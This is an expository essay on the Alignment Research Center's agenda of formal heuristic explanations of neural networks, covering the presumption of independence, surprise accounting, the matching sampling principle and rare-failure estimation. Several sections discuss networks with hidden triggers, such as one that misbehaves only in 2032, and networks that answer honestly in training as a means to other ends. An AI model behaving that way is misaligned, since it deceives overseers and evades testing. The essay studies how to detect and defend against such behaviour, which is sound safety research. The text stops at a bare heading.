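# Searching for formal explanations of neural networks during training

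## What counts as a formal explanation of a network's behavior

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, written θ. Training adjusts θ until the network's outputs fit the data. The trained parameters determine everything the network computes, but reading them does not tell a person why the network behaves as it does. A formal explanation, written π, is meant to help by using a mathematical language to describe the structure in θ. From π, an algorithm should be able to work out how the network behaves on average, including on inputs that nobody has tried.

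The proposal comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that aims to align future machine learning systems with human interests. It has a reputation among AI safety groups for being unusually theoretical, as a visitor recounts in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021 and returned as executive director in 2026, with Jacob Hilton as vice-president of research. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the plan to find explanations for what a network does during training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and use the predictions to train it better. ARC also calls π a "heuristic explanation", a "heuristic argument" or "advice".

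### Failures that tests do not reach

Developers ordinarily find out how a network behaves by running it on many inputs. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very skeptical of its programme and begins to explain why in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*. His later post *Low Probability Estimation* describes the limit of testing. Suppose a developer runs a network 10,000 times and sees no catastrophe. The true rate might be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a trillion, and the developer cannot tell which from the tests. More runs would only lower the rate that testing can detect. Rates this low still matter, partly because a system in use runs for far longer than any test, and partly because its inputs in use may differ from the test inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that such a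 shift can make a rare failure much more likely.

Other failures stay hidden because of how the network works. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk from October 2025, Hilton describes a network that works out the current year from each input and behaves normally unless that year is 2032. To catch this without looking inside the network, a tester would have to forge documents from 2032, and a capable network would probably detect the inconsistencies. A cleaner example uses a cryptographic hash function, which is quick to compute but designed to be infeasible to run backwards. If a network misbehaved only on inputs whose hash was a long string of zeros, a search through inputs might never find one.

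Adversarial training does not solve this problem. A red team searches for inputs that cause bad behavior, and the developer trains the network until those inputs no longer cause it. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* objects that the red team must find at least one bad input, and may never find one if the failure is rare enough. But the parameters contain the mechanism that checks for 2032 even when no one has found such an input, and ARC hopes to estimate from the parameters how often that mechanism would activate.

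### Proof, sampling and reasoning from the weights

Many questions of this kind reduce to computing an average. For example, if catastrophic outputs score 1 and all others score 0, the average score over a range of inputs is the probability of catastrophe.

We can know such an average in three different ways, and we can try all of them on a small circuit of logic gates. Our example is the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), where each of the input bits x₁, x₂ and x₃ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. We want to know how often the whole circuit outputs 1.

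A proof can establish the answer with certainty by checking all eight possible inputs. Only (1, 1, 1) produces a 1, so the answer is exactly 1/8. But n input bits have 2ⁿ settings, so a proof about a large network has to replace this enumeration with an argument about structure. Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues worked in this way to prove several lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer (the architecture behind language models). The brute-force proof gave the tightest bound but was very long, and shorter proofs gave looser bounds. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes, partly from these results, that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, even incidentally, and assume the worst about each. Proving that structure is absent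 is especially hard. The decimal digits of pi look random, and a tenth of them seem to be zeros, but ARC counts a proof of this among the things mathematicians consider out of reach.

Sampling requires no understanding of the circuit. If we run the circuit on 1,000 random inputs, about 125 of them will produce a 1. The estimated fraction will typically be off by about one percentage point, and four times as many samples would halve the error. Sampling is hard to beat because it works for any function, however complicated. But like testing, it usually misses events much rarer than one over the number of samples, and it doesn't explain the estimate it produces.

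The third way is to calculate the average from the circuit's structure, guessing wherever an exact calculation would be too hard. This works only if the rule for guessing is sensible.

### The presumption of independence

ARC's rule appears in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), by Christiano and two ARC colleagues, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. The paper starts from a habit common among mathematicians. When they need to estimate the average of a product XY and know nothing about how X and Y are related, they treat the two as unrelated and multiply their separate averages: E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. They keep this estimate until someone points out a connection.

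The first example is the twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, the expected number of pairs up to N is about N/(ln N)². This argument takes two lines, while mathematicians have failed for generations to find a proof. But the same method can be badly wrong, since it predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by one. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. For twin primes, the known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30%. One of them is that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so more likely to be prime.

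The rule estimates the circuit's output gate by gate. Each input is 1 with probability 1/2, so multiplying gives 1/4 for (x₁ AND x₂) and 1/4 for (x₂ AND x₃). Multiplying these gives 1/16 for the output, which is half the true value of 1/8. The error comes from the last step, because the two inner gates share x₂ and so tend to output 1 together. The explanation π is the fact that both gates take x₂ as an input. With π, the calculation splits into two cases. If x₂ is 0, the output is 0. If x₂ is 1, the output depends only on x₁ and x₃, which are independent, so it is 1 with probability 1/4. The average of 0 and 1/4 is 1/8.

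An explanation in this sense lists the places where the default guess fails, with enough detail to correct it. Christiano and colleagues work through a slightly larger circuit in which a shared input again makes the naive rule give the wrong value, 30/64 instead of 2/8. In a neural network, the quantities are neuron activations instead of bits, and the structure to record includes correlations among them. Cumulant propagation, ARC's main technique so far, tracks these correlations layer by layer.

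Nobody has yet turned the rule into a complete system. The 2022 paper lists six properties that a reasonable method of estimation should have. For instance, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and an irrelevant argument should not change its estimate. The three authors knew of no method with all six properties. Their best attempt takes advice about which correlations to track, and it often produces "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

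Even with a perfect method, a sound argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are unknown and each is either +1 or −1, so the default guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof moves the estimate further from the truth. Someone who picks arguments to mislead can usually succeed, so it matters who or what searches for the explanation.

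### The estimator and what it reads

A proof can be checked by a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". Christiano, Neyman and Xu want a counterpart for heuristic arguments, a program that always returns a best guess and revises it as it receives more arguments. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, Neyman gives the version for neural networks, an estimator G that takes the network's parameters θ, an explanation π and a tolerance ε, and returns an estimate of the network's average output. A smaller ε requires a more accurate answer and lets G run longer. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, Christiano replaces the tolerance with a family of estimators, one for each computing budget, which is roughly equivalent. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, with a short enough π, G can always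 do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation.

The outside explainer *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates the roles of π and G with a four-digit combination lock that may or may not open. Trying every combination takes 10,000 attempts. If an X-ray shows that the lock can open only when the first digit is 8, then 1,000 attempts are enough. The X-ray finding corresponds to π, and the procedure that uses it corresponds to G.

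A person can understand that finding, but the scheme only requires an algorithm to be able to read π. ARC expects the structures inside neural networks to be far too complex for people to understand fully, and it allows π to be as large and as incomprehensible as the network. ARC wants a complete account that a program can follow, while most research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, aims for a partial one that people can understand. Hilton grants that "explanation" may be a poor word for this. In the formal conjecture, π is a string of bits, and in the algorithms ARC has worked out, it might be something like a decomposition of a matrix into simpler parts.

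Under this scheme, an explanation π is good to the extent that it lets the estimator G make accurate estimates. A researcher can measure that without asking whether anyone finds the explanation illuminating. But nobody can read π and judge whether it makes sense, so people have to trust G and the process that produced π.

### What "mechanistic" means

ARC also requires G to be mechanistic. Without this condition, G could match sampling by ignoring π and sampling the network's outputs on random inputs.

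ARC illustrates the condition with a network that takes n bits as input. Suppose π is a crude calculation that puts the average output at 0 and contains nothing else useful. G then runs the network on 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampling estimator would return 1, on the assumption that the 100 inputs are representative. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ. It counts the 100 cases it has checked and keeps the default of 0 for all the others, since there is no structural reason to change that default. With n = 20, this is about 0.0001.

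This looks perverse, and the mechanistic answer is wildly wrong if the network does output 1 everywhere. ARC accepts this because it believes that such uniform behavior would have a short explanation, and it wants G to answer 1 only after receiving that explanation. The strictness makes more sense for the network whose behavior changes in 2032. A hundred good outputs from that network don't show how it will behave in the cases that matter, and an estimator that extrapolated from them would make the same mistake as the tests.

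In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer, a physicist at ARC, states the condition as a rule never to assume that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. The rule applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole. If two neurons fire together on 100 samples, the estimator must not be used to infer from those samples that they fire together in general.

Winer's example is a sum over all the numbers up to 2³⁰, in which a number counts +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. A sampler checks m of the numbers, adds up the results and divides by m. A mechanistic estimator presumes that the two signs are equally common and that each number's sign is independent of the others. It checks the same m numbers and adds up the same results, but divides by 2³⁰ instead of m. The estimator may choose the m numbers at random, because the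 rule is about extrapolation, not randomness.

The word "mechanistic" still has no formal definition. ARC loosely describes a mechanistic estimate as deductive, because it is drawn from the reasons for a behavior, and sampling as inductive, because it infers that some reason exists without finding it. According to Hilton, ARC's researchers can classify most cases with some confidence, but not by a test that an outsider could apply. Winer warns readers that they will not come away with a complete sense of the concept. The matching sampling principle contains the word, so nobody could strictly prove or refute the principle without a formal definition. The speed and accuracy of a particular estimator are easier to check.

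### Two intended uses

ARC has two applications in mind for G and π. Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* presents both as ways to make a system keep behaving well outside the conditions of its training.

The first is low probability estimation, or estimating how often a network produces some specified output when the output is too rare to turn up in samples. Suppose a second program, a catastrophe detector, labels each of the network's outputs as catastrophic or safe, and analyzing its internals shows that it raises the alarm only when three conditions hold at once. If each condition holds on one input in a million, and the structure of the network shows that the three are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. ARC estimates that sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find this, whereas estimating the three conditions separately takes about three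 million. If the conditions instead always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. With such an estimate, a developer could train the network to lower it without ever having seen a catastrophe. The red team's job would also be easier, because it would only need to supply a range of inputs that might contain a trigger. For the 2032 network, Hilton suggests randomizing the president's name and other details in the forged documents, in the hope that some combination would pass. Matolcsi doubts that the multiplication will work on real inputs. Three bad qualities of a prompt, such as being untrue, unnecessary and unkind, may well occur together in the world for reasons that appear nowhere in the network, which is one form of the problem of empirical regularities.

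The second use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags cases where an output looks normal but arises for an unusual reason. Christiano describes it in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 account of joint work with Xu, whom Filan (2023) later interviewed about it. For example, a diamond sits in a vault, and a network predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Researchers collect cases in which the diamond stayed in the vault, and find the explanation π for why the network predicts pictures of a diamond in those cases. On a new input, they check whether π still accounts for the prediction. If a thief has swapped in a fake or tampered with the cameras, the predicted picture is the same, but π no longer accounts for it. A network might also give honest answers in training only as a means to some other end, and the same check might detect when it stops. The difficulty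 is deciding which new reasons are harmless. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi imagines a thief who sends a swarm of nanobots for the diamond and an AI guard that shoots them down with its own swarm. The diamond stays in the vault for a reason that no training case contained, so the detector might well raise a false alarm. In 2026 Winer wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, and that ARC had mostly set it aside while it worked on explaining why networks perform well.

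## The original argument for searching in parallel with training

In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), Christiano considered how to find explanations for networks with billions of parameters. He divided ARC's plan into three tasks: defining explanations formally, finding them for the behaviors that matter, and checking whether a particular output arose for the reason an explanation gives. He expected significant progress on the definition and the check within six months. But he admitted that he had "no simple intuitive story" of why the search should be feasible, and he named it as the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. He did argue that the search might take a manageable amount of computation if it ran alongside the network's training.

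### From a definition to a search

As with the diamond in the vault, an explanation has to be specific enough to distinguish a real scene from a tampered camera. Christiano's example is a network that often predicts that a camera will show a smiling human face. As a caricature, he imagined one neuron that represents whether a person is in front of the camera, in which case finding that neuron would be most of the work. He doubted that real networks contain anything this simple, but thought the task would be much the same if the information were spread across many neurons. He considered this a fairly unambitious goal by the standards of interpretability research, since nobody has to understand the result.

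With a formal definition of explanation, a program could score how well any candidate π explains a behavior, so it could search for a good π by proposing candidates and keeping the best. Training a network is a similar search, where the candidates are settings of θ and the score is the loss, a measure of the network's error on its data. Methods that work for training might therefore also work for finding explanations.

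But a precise definition can still be a bad one. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an estimator that accepts only proofs that a quantity lies between two bounds, and returns the midpoint. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, and suppose nobody can prove anything else about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) equals 1, so estimates of the four should add up to 1. But the estimator returns 1/2 for each, so its estimates add up to 2. Searching for arguments to give this estimator would be useless, even though the search would be well defined.

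A search must also be able to find explanations that fit the definition. Xu told Filan in 2023 that the hardest part of the plan was to formalize heuristic arguments "in a way that makes them findable". If findability did not matter, ARC could use mathematical proofs, which already have a formal definition.

### Counting parameters

Christiano's simplest hope was that an explanation needs no more parameters than the network. His example is the correlation between the words "happy" and "smile" in GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Perhaps 175 billion parameters are enough to write down a heuristic argument for that correlation. The length of the argument would then limit how long a search for it could take.

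The comparison is easiest for exhaustive search, which tries every possibility, although nobody could ever run one at this scale. If each parameter takes 16 bits, there are 2 to the power of 2.8 trillion possible networks of this size, and just as many possible explanations. Trying all the explanations therefore takes no longer than trying all the networks, if scoring an explanation takes no longer than scoring a network.

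Even here, the number of parameters is only a loose guide to how long the search takes, because the search can stop once it finds a network that is good enough. If one setting in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ performs well, random guessing will find one after about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, whether the network has a million parameters or 175 billion. To keep up, the search for an explanation would also have to succeed within about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts. An explanation that merely fits into 175 billion parameters could take far longer to find.

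Local search is closer to real training. It starts from a random network, tries small random changes until one lowers the loss, keeps that change and repeats. Christiano's argument now has to work at every step. Suppose we have a good explanation of the network at step N, and the search then finds a small change that improves the network. If an equally small change is enough to update the explanation, finding it should take no longer than finding the change to the network. By repeating this, we would reach the end of training with a good explanation, having used about as much computation on the explanation as on the network. Explaining the initial network looks manageable, because a random network should have little structure to explain.

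In a hypothetical case where a change to the network takes 30 bits to specify, there are 2³⁰ possible changes, or about a billion. If the explanation also needs a 30-bit change, the search has another billion candidates to try. If it needs a 50-bit change, there are 2⁵⁰ candidates, about a million times as many, and the search may have to repeat that extra work at every step. The argument therefore has to assume that each small change to the network requires a change to the explanation that is no larger.

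In practice, developers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts all the parameters at once to reduce the loss. Christiano wrote that this is more complicated to analyze than local search. He thought it "very plausible" that an argument that worked for local search would extend to gradient descent, but he didn't show how to extend it.

### Surprise accounting

The search also needs a score. In 2024 Hilton described a candidate for ARC called surprise accounting, which measures how surprising a behavior remains once we have an explanation of it. The unit is the bit. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin that lands heads carries one bit. The total has two parts:

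total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation

The first part counts the facts about the network that must be true for the explanation to fit and that have not already been explained. This part penalizes long explanations, and the second part penalizes explanations that leave the behavior unlikely.

Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves take the same eight inputs and feed into a final OR gate. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. The table gives the bit counts for four explanations of why, each better than the last.

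| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally well have been FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. The final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs. Noting this adds one bit to the explanation, because the gate might have been an AND, but it reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits.

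The next pattern concerns 15 pairs of matching wires, each with one wire in each half. In the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one of the two wires has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both have one or neither does. As a result, the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, and the probability of TRUE rises from 0.75 to 0.78125. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits and saves just over 15, so the total hardly changes.

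The last pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so this adds seven bits. This pattern and the NOT gates together make the bottom half the negation of the top half. Since a statement or its negation is always true, the output is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

To judge whether an explanation with fewer than 23 bits might exist, Hilton suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. He built this circuit by choosing the top half at random and then adding a negated copy, so he knew it had no further structure, except possibly by chance. By the same standard, a table of memorized facts is an acceptable explanation of a network if no other explanation has a lower total.

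For a neural network, the plan is to start with a generic explanation that has free parameters, such as the choice of "same" or "different" for each pair of wires. Gradient descent would then adjust these parameters to reduce total surprise. Hilton expected that this would have to happen in parallel with training, so that the explanation could account for how the network was optimized, including any backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behavior). His circuit suggests one reason. A search run only on the finished circuit might discard the pattern of NOT gates, because it barely reduces total surprise until the search also finds the pattern of AND and OR gates. The search would have found both at once if it had followed the copying of the top half.

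Much of the scheme is still informal. The OR gate counts as one bit only because Hilton compares the circuit with others whose gates are AND or OR with equal probability. A different comparison class would give a different number of bits, and one reader objected that the count should also include the bits needed to specify which gate the explanation is about. ARC conceded that the choice of class is somewhat arbitrary and that this is an obstacle to formalizing the method. ARC also cannot simply adopt minimum description length, an established way of choosing the simplest model that fits some data. That method would select a simpler circuit that always outputs TRUE, whereas ARC wants to know why this particular circuit does so.

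The example also starts from a fact checked on every input, which is impossible for a large network. Hilton suggests starting with a claim that sampling can support, such as "this failure happens less than once in a million runs", and finding the best explanation of it. That explanation might imply a much lower failure rate. In the circuit, the 23-bit explanation is probably also the best explanation of why the output is TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, and it implies that the output is TRUE on all of them.

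A commenter on Hilton's later overview of the agenda objected that surprise accounting would be a useful measure for systems that people can already interpret, but doesn't show how to understand them better. The overview describes the method as "an informal framework with many missing details", and ARC lists designing efficient search algorithms as a separate problem.

### A counterexample and its repair

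Christiano did not believe that explanations are always smaller than the things they explain, though this was his simplest hope. His counterexample is the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that update at each step by a fixed rule about their neighbors. The rule takes perhaps 200 bits to state, but some correlation between distant cells might be explained only by the behavior of a particular pattern of 250 cells. Listing which of those cells are alive takes about 250 bits, more than the rule, and other patterns could be larger.

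His repair builds on a smaller pattern. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes scientists who observe only two cells, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each is alive on 0.1% of steps. If the two were unrelated, A would be alive and B alive 100 steps later on 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists see this on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The cause is the glider, a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps and so takes 100 steps to travel from A to B.

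The scientists have trained a model that reproduces their readings by filling a large grid at random and running the rule. Treating the cells as independent gives an estimate of 0.0001%, with no connection between A and B. A better estimate takes gliders into account. A glider appears by chance at about 0.004% of positions in the random grid, and one on the right diagonal will usually pass through A and then B, which raises the estimate to about 0.004%. The observed rate is still two and a half times as high, but the estimate is deliberately crude and would be easy to improve.

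Gliders are not part of the rule, so an explanation that grew only as the model's parameters changed might never include them. But gliders can cause a strong correlation only if they are common, and a search can find common patterns by running the grid. About one position in 25,000 (0.004%) holds a glider. A search that uses as much computation as the model uses to simulate random cells should therefore encounter gliders as quickly as the model does. A pattern of 250 cells would almost never appear by chance. If it matters, something must make it common, such as smaller patterns that grow into it, and running the grid should then reveal it too.

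The repaired argument limits only how much computation it takes to find an explanation, and no longer limits the explanation's length. ARC conjectures that finding an explanation is never harder than finding and running the model. If this conjecture holds and ARC can define explanations formally, a search can efficiently learn the explanation in parallel with the network. Christiano's evidence was that the conjecture looked plausible to him and that ARC had not yet found a clear counterexample.

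The conjecture doesn't specify how many runs of the model the search may use. For gliders, part of one run is enough. But a failure that occurs once in a trillion runs may depend on an equally rare pattern, which a search that relied on running the model would be as unlikely to encounter as ordinary testing. The search would have to find out about such a failure from the parameters, as with the network that misbehaves in 2032. For those cases, the argument still depends on the stepwise premise.

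### How much of the argument is proved

The count for exhaustive search is simple arithmetic, and it holds if explanations are short enough and quick enough to score. The argument for local search also holds if its premise is true. But Christiano offered no proof of the premise, and it doesn't follow from the existence of short explanations. ARC's no-coincidence principle, which *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* calls the cornerstone of the agenda, would at best guarantee a short explanation at every step of training, and consecutive explanations could still have almost nothing in common.

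Suppose a network has been memorizing its answers, and a small change to its parameters shifts it towards applying a general rule. The best explanation might be a long table of answers just before the change and the rule just after it. If the rule had been forming gradually in the parameters, the search could have added it to the explanation gradually too, leaving only a small change to make at the end. But if the search had missed the early traces of the rule because including them didn't yet improve the explanation's score, it would have to find the whole rule at once. The stepwise premise implies that the search never faces such a jump, or faces one too rarely to matter.

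No worked example shows whether this argument is correct. Mike Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial case of identifying structure and turning it into something an estimator can use.

The argument extends to gradient descent by analogy, but the requirement is much harder to meet there. Exhaustive and local search are slow ways to find a network, so a search for explanations that only has to keep pace with them can use a lot of computation. Gradient descent finds good networks with a tiny fraction of that computation, and the search for explanations would have to become faster to the same degree. That requires a score that shows how to improve an explanation as reliably as the loss shows how to improve a network.

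Christiano recognized that counting parameters would not settle this. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, he considers the Fermat test, a quick test for primes that some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test for many years before they found better tests, which are only somewhat more complicated. Christiano hoped for a way to write a better test that would take fewer additional parameters than the Fermat test itself. He said this would be "very suggestive" but not decisive, because gradient descent might still learn one test more easily than the other.

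A valid argument can make an estimate worse, and a search may select such arguments because its score rewards them. Suppose a search looks up four terms of a long sum of +1s and −1s, finds +1, −1, −1 and +1, and reports only the two positive ones. The estimate rises from 0 to 2, although the four terms add up to 0. In his interview with Filan, Xu proposes giving the estimator everything the search looked at. Then a search with no information about a value before looking it up should be as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it. But for a large network, the record of the search might be enormous, and the estimator would have to account for all of it within its own budget.

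### The shell-game objection

Because so much depends on the search, a skeptic could say that ARC has divided alignment into parts, made progress on some of them, and moved all the difficulty into "finding explanations". In that case, solving the other parts would not make alignment any easier. Christiano raised this objection himself in 2022 and compared the situation to a shell game, in which the pea is always under another cup.

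Christiano replied that this would at least be a different kind of difficulty. Much of the traditional worry about alignment is that nobody can define what we want from an AI system. If ARC could define explanations and show how to use them, the remaining problem would be a search with a computable score. Researchers could try algorithms on it, measure their progress and look for proofs that it is impossible in general. He thought this would deal with part of the fundamental difficulty even if the search turned out to be intractable.

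He also expected some benefits if the search failed only in the worst case. Interpretability researchers would have a precise goal and a way to measure whether they were meeting it, and some search algorithms might work well enough on the networks people actually build. Clear examples of behaviors that resist explanation would also be useful, because he thought most obstacles to ARC's search would hinder interpretability in general. If the search failed completely, he suspected the underlying problem might be that no efficient method can tell good actions from bad ones that look the same.

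This is a good reply to the charge that nothing would be gained, but it depends on ARC completing the other two tasks. Without a formal definition, there is no score to compute and the search isn't well-posed. Christiano accepted that order of work and planned to spend around 30% of ARC's research on finding explanations rather than 70%, despite the greater risk, because the question would be much easier to discuss once ARC had a better definition of "explanation". In 2026 he rejected the shell-game charge again in a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. By then the postponed problem was how to handle facts about real-world data, and he argued that ARC could reasonably leave it until researchers knew whether they could explain networks in purely computational settings.

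## The train-and-explain conjecture

Christiano's 2022 argument relied on a score for explanations, but ARC had no firm standard for when an explanation was good enough. ARC adopted one in November 2025, in *Competing with sampling*, which requires that an explanation let the estimator do at least as well as sampling. The matching sampling principle holds that such an explanation always exists. The train-and-explain version adds that an algorithm can find it while the network trains, using compute proportional to that used for training.

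### The matching sampling principle in full

To state the principle precisely, ARC first quantifies the error of sampling. If you estimate a network's average output by running it on N random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC writes N as 1/ε², so a tolerance ε of 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 samples and an expected squared error of 0.0001 times the variance.

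Let M be an architecture, meaning the fixed layout of a network, and let M_θ be the network that results from giving it the parameters θ. Its input x is a string of random bits. ARC's first version of the principle reads:

For every architecture M, there is an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π of length at most O(|θ|) such that, for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), where Time(M_θ) is the time that the network takes to process one input.
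2. The squared error of G's estimate is at most ε² × Var(M_θ).
3. G is mechanistic.

O(|θ|) means at most some fixed multiple of the length of θ, and the O in the time bound has the same meaning. G can therefore run for about as long as a sampler needs for 1/ε² runs, and its error must be no larger than the sampler's.

The conjecture introduces G before θ, so a single estimator has to work for every network with the same architecture, including networks whose parameters someone chose to defeat it. It also introduces π before ε, so the same explanation has to work for every computing budget. ARC limits the length of π mainly so that updating π during training takes no longer than updating the network.

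M_θ takes random bits as input, but it can consist of a generative model that turns those bits into realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals, followed by the network that classifies the pictures. For safety purposes, M_θ also includes the catastrophe detector that labels the network's outputs.

Statisticians have better methods than averaging plain random samples. Importance sampling, for example, draws the most informative inputs more often and then corrects for this. ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) credits Neyman and colleagues with the broader conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can match any estimation procedure. This almost follows from the principle. A sampling program is itself a function of random bits, and if it is unbiased, its average output is the quantity we want to know. We can therefore treat the program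 as the architecture M and set ε to 1. The principle then gives us a mechanistic estimator that takes about as long as the program and whose error is no larger. This doesn't quite prove the conjecture, because the principle might give us a different estimator for every sampling program.

### A circuit with 1,024 cases

A simple circuit illustrates ARC's reason for believing the principle. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, and the presumption of independence predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference, since their average has a typical error of half a percentage point. If the circuit's 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were like independent coin flips, chance would almost never produce a gap this large, so some structure must be responsible for it.

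Perhaps different gates share inputs, as in (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), and G can correct its estimate from π alone.

Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output. The circuit then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, and its output is 1 for 502 of them. That count needs no further explanation, because it is only 10 away from an even split of 512, and the number of heads in 1,024 fair coin flips is typically off by about 16. So π records that the other 90 bits have no effect, and G computes the 49% by running the circuit on the 1,024 cases.

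Now suppose G has time for only 512 runs. A sampler with the same budget draws 512 random inputs. The variance of the output is about 0.25, so the sampler's expected squared error is 0.25/512, or about 0.00049, which is a typical error of 2.2 percentage points.

G instead runs 512 different cases and assumes an average of 1/2 for the remaining 512. The cases it has run add no error. Each remaining case is off by 1/2 in either direction, so the expected squared error of their sum is 512 × 0.25 = 128. Dividing by 1,024² gives an expected squared error of about 0.00012 for the average over all 1,024 cases, or a typical error of 1.1 percentage points. The table compares the two methods at several budgets.

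| Runs of the circuit | Expected squared error of sampling | Expected squared error of checking cases and presuming 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0039 | 0.00023 |
| 512 | 0.00049 | 0.00012 |
| 960 | 0.00026 | 0.000015 |
| 1,024 | 0.00024 | 0 |

Sampling comes closest to G at 512 runs, where its squared error is four times as large as G's. One factor of two arises because G takes into account which bits matter and never runs the same case twice. The other arises because G assigns 1/2 to the cases it has not run, whereas sampling extrapolates from the cases it has run. ARC expects many problems to have a similar range of budgets, where the best mechanistic estimate is only modestly better than sampling, which is why the principle is stated in terms of matching sampling rather than beating it.

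If the circuit output 1 in 90% of the 1,024 cases, the presumption of 1/2 would be badly wrong. After 512 runs, G would estimate about 70%, while a sampler would typically be within a percentage point or two of 90%. ARC would attribute G's error to structure missing from π, as with the network that always outputs 1. That argument assumes the no-coincidence principle and is only as strong as that principle.

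### Matching is not enough for rare failures

Matching the accuracy of sampling would not, on its own, help estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a network fails on one input in a trillion, and we score failures as 1 and everything else as 0. The variance is then about 10⁻¹². With 10,000 samples, the principle allows a squared error of 10⁻¹⁶, or an error of 10⁻⁸, which is 10,000 times the failure rate. An estimator that always returned 0 would meet this accuracy requirement. The requirement rules out that estimator only at about a trillion samples, when sampling would probably find a failure too.

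ARC is therefore also relying on the hope that an estimator able to match sampling on every network, however unstructured, will do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a great deal of structure. The 10-bit circuit shows how this could happen, since a single fact about its structure makes an exact answer possible after 1,024 runs. The catastrophe detector with three independent conditions is a more dramatic example. But the principle does not imply that trained networks will be like these examples, and both of ARC's intended applications need an estimator that does better than sampling.

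### An explanation that contains the answer

ARC's first version of the principle also has a loophole. The explanation π could be the network's average output, written as a number, and G could copy it. π would then be a few dozen bits long, G would take almost no time to run, and the estimate would be nearly perfect. But the explanation would be useless, because anyone who could write it would already know the average output.

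ARC closes the loophole by testing π on questions that arise only after π is complete. The network now takes two inputs, a context c and the random input x. For a language model, c might be the first half of a prompt and x the second half. G has to estimate the average output over x for a random c, and the accuracy requirement becomes:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

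Here E_c is an average over contexts, and E_x and Var_x are the average and variance over inputs. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ different answers, far too many for an explanation the size of a network to list. The remedy requires a long c, because with a 10-bit context π could still list all 1,024 answers.

The requirement applies to the average error over contexts, and ARC explains why it cannot apply to every context separately. Some networks can treat c as a computer program and run it on x. Because π cannot depend on c, being accurate for every c would require predicting the behavior of every possible program without an explanation of any of them. The principle therefore allows large errors on a small share of contexts.

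ARC also considers an extreme case in which the architecture is a universal computer, θ is a program, and the computer stops after a million steps. We can rewrite any other architecture as a program by adding a fixed number of bits, so an estimator for this case would establish the whole principle. In a variant without an explanation, c is a random program and G has to estimate c's average output from c alone. As G's budget grows, its estimate must approach the right answer for every program, however intricate. ARC thinks such a G would have to search systematically for structure on its own, which π is meant to make unnecessary.

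### One explanation for all typical questions

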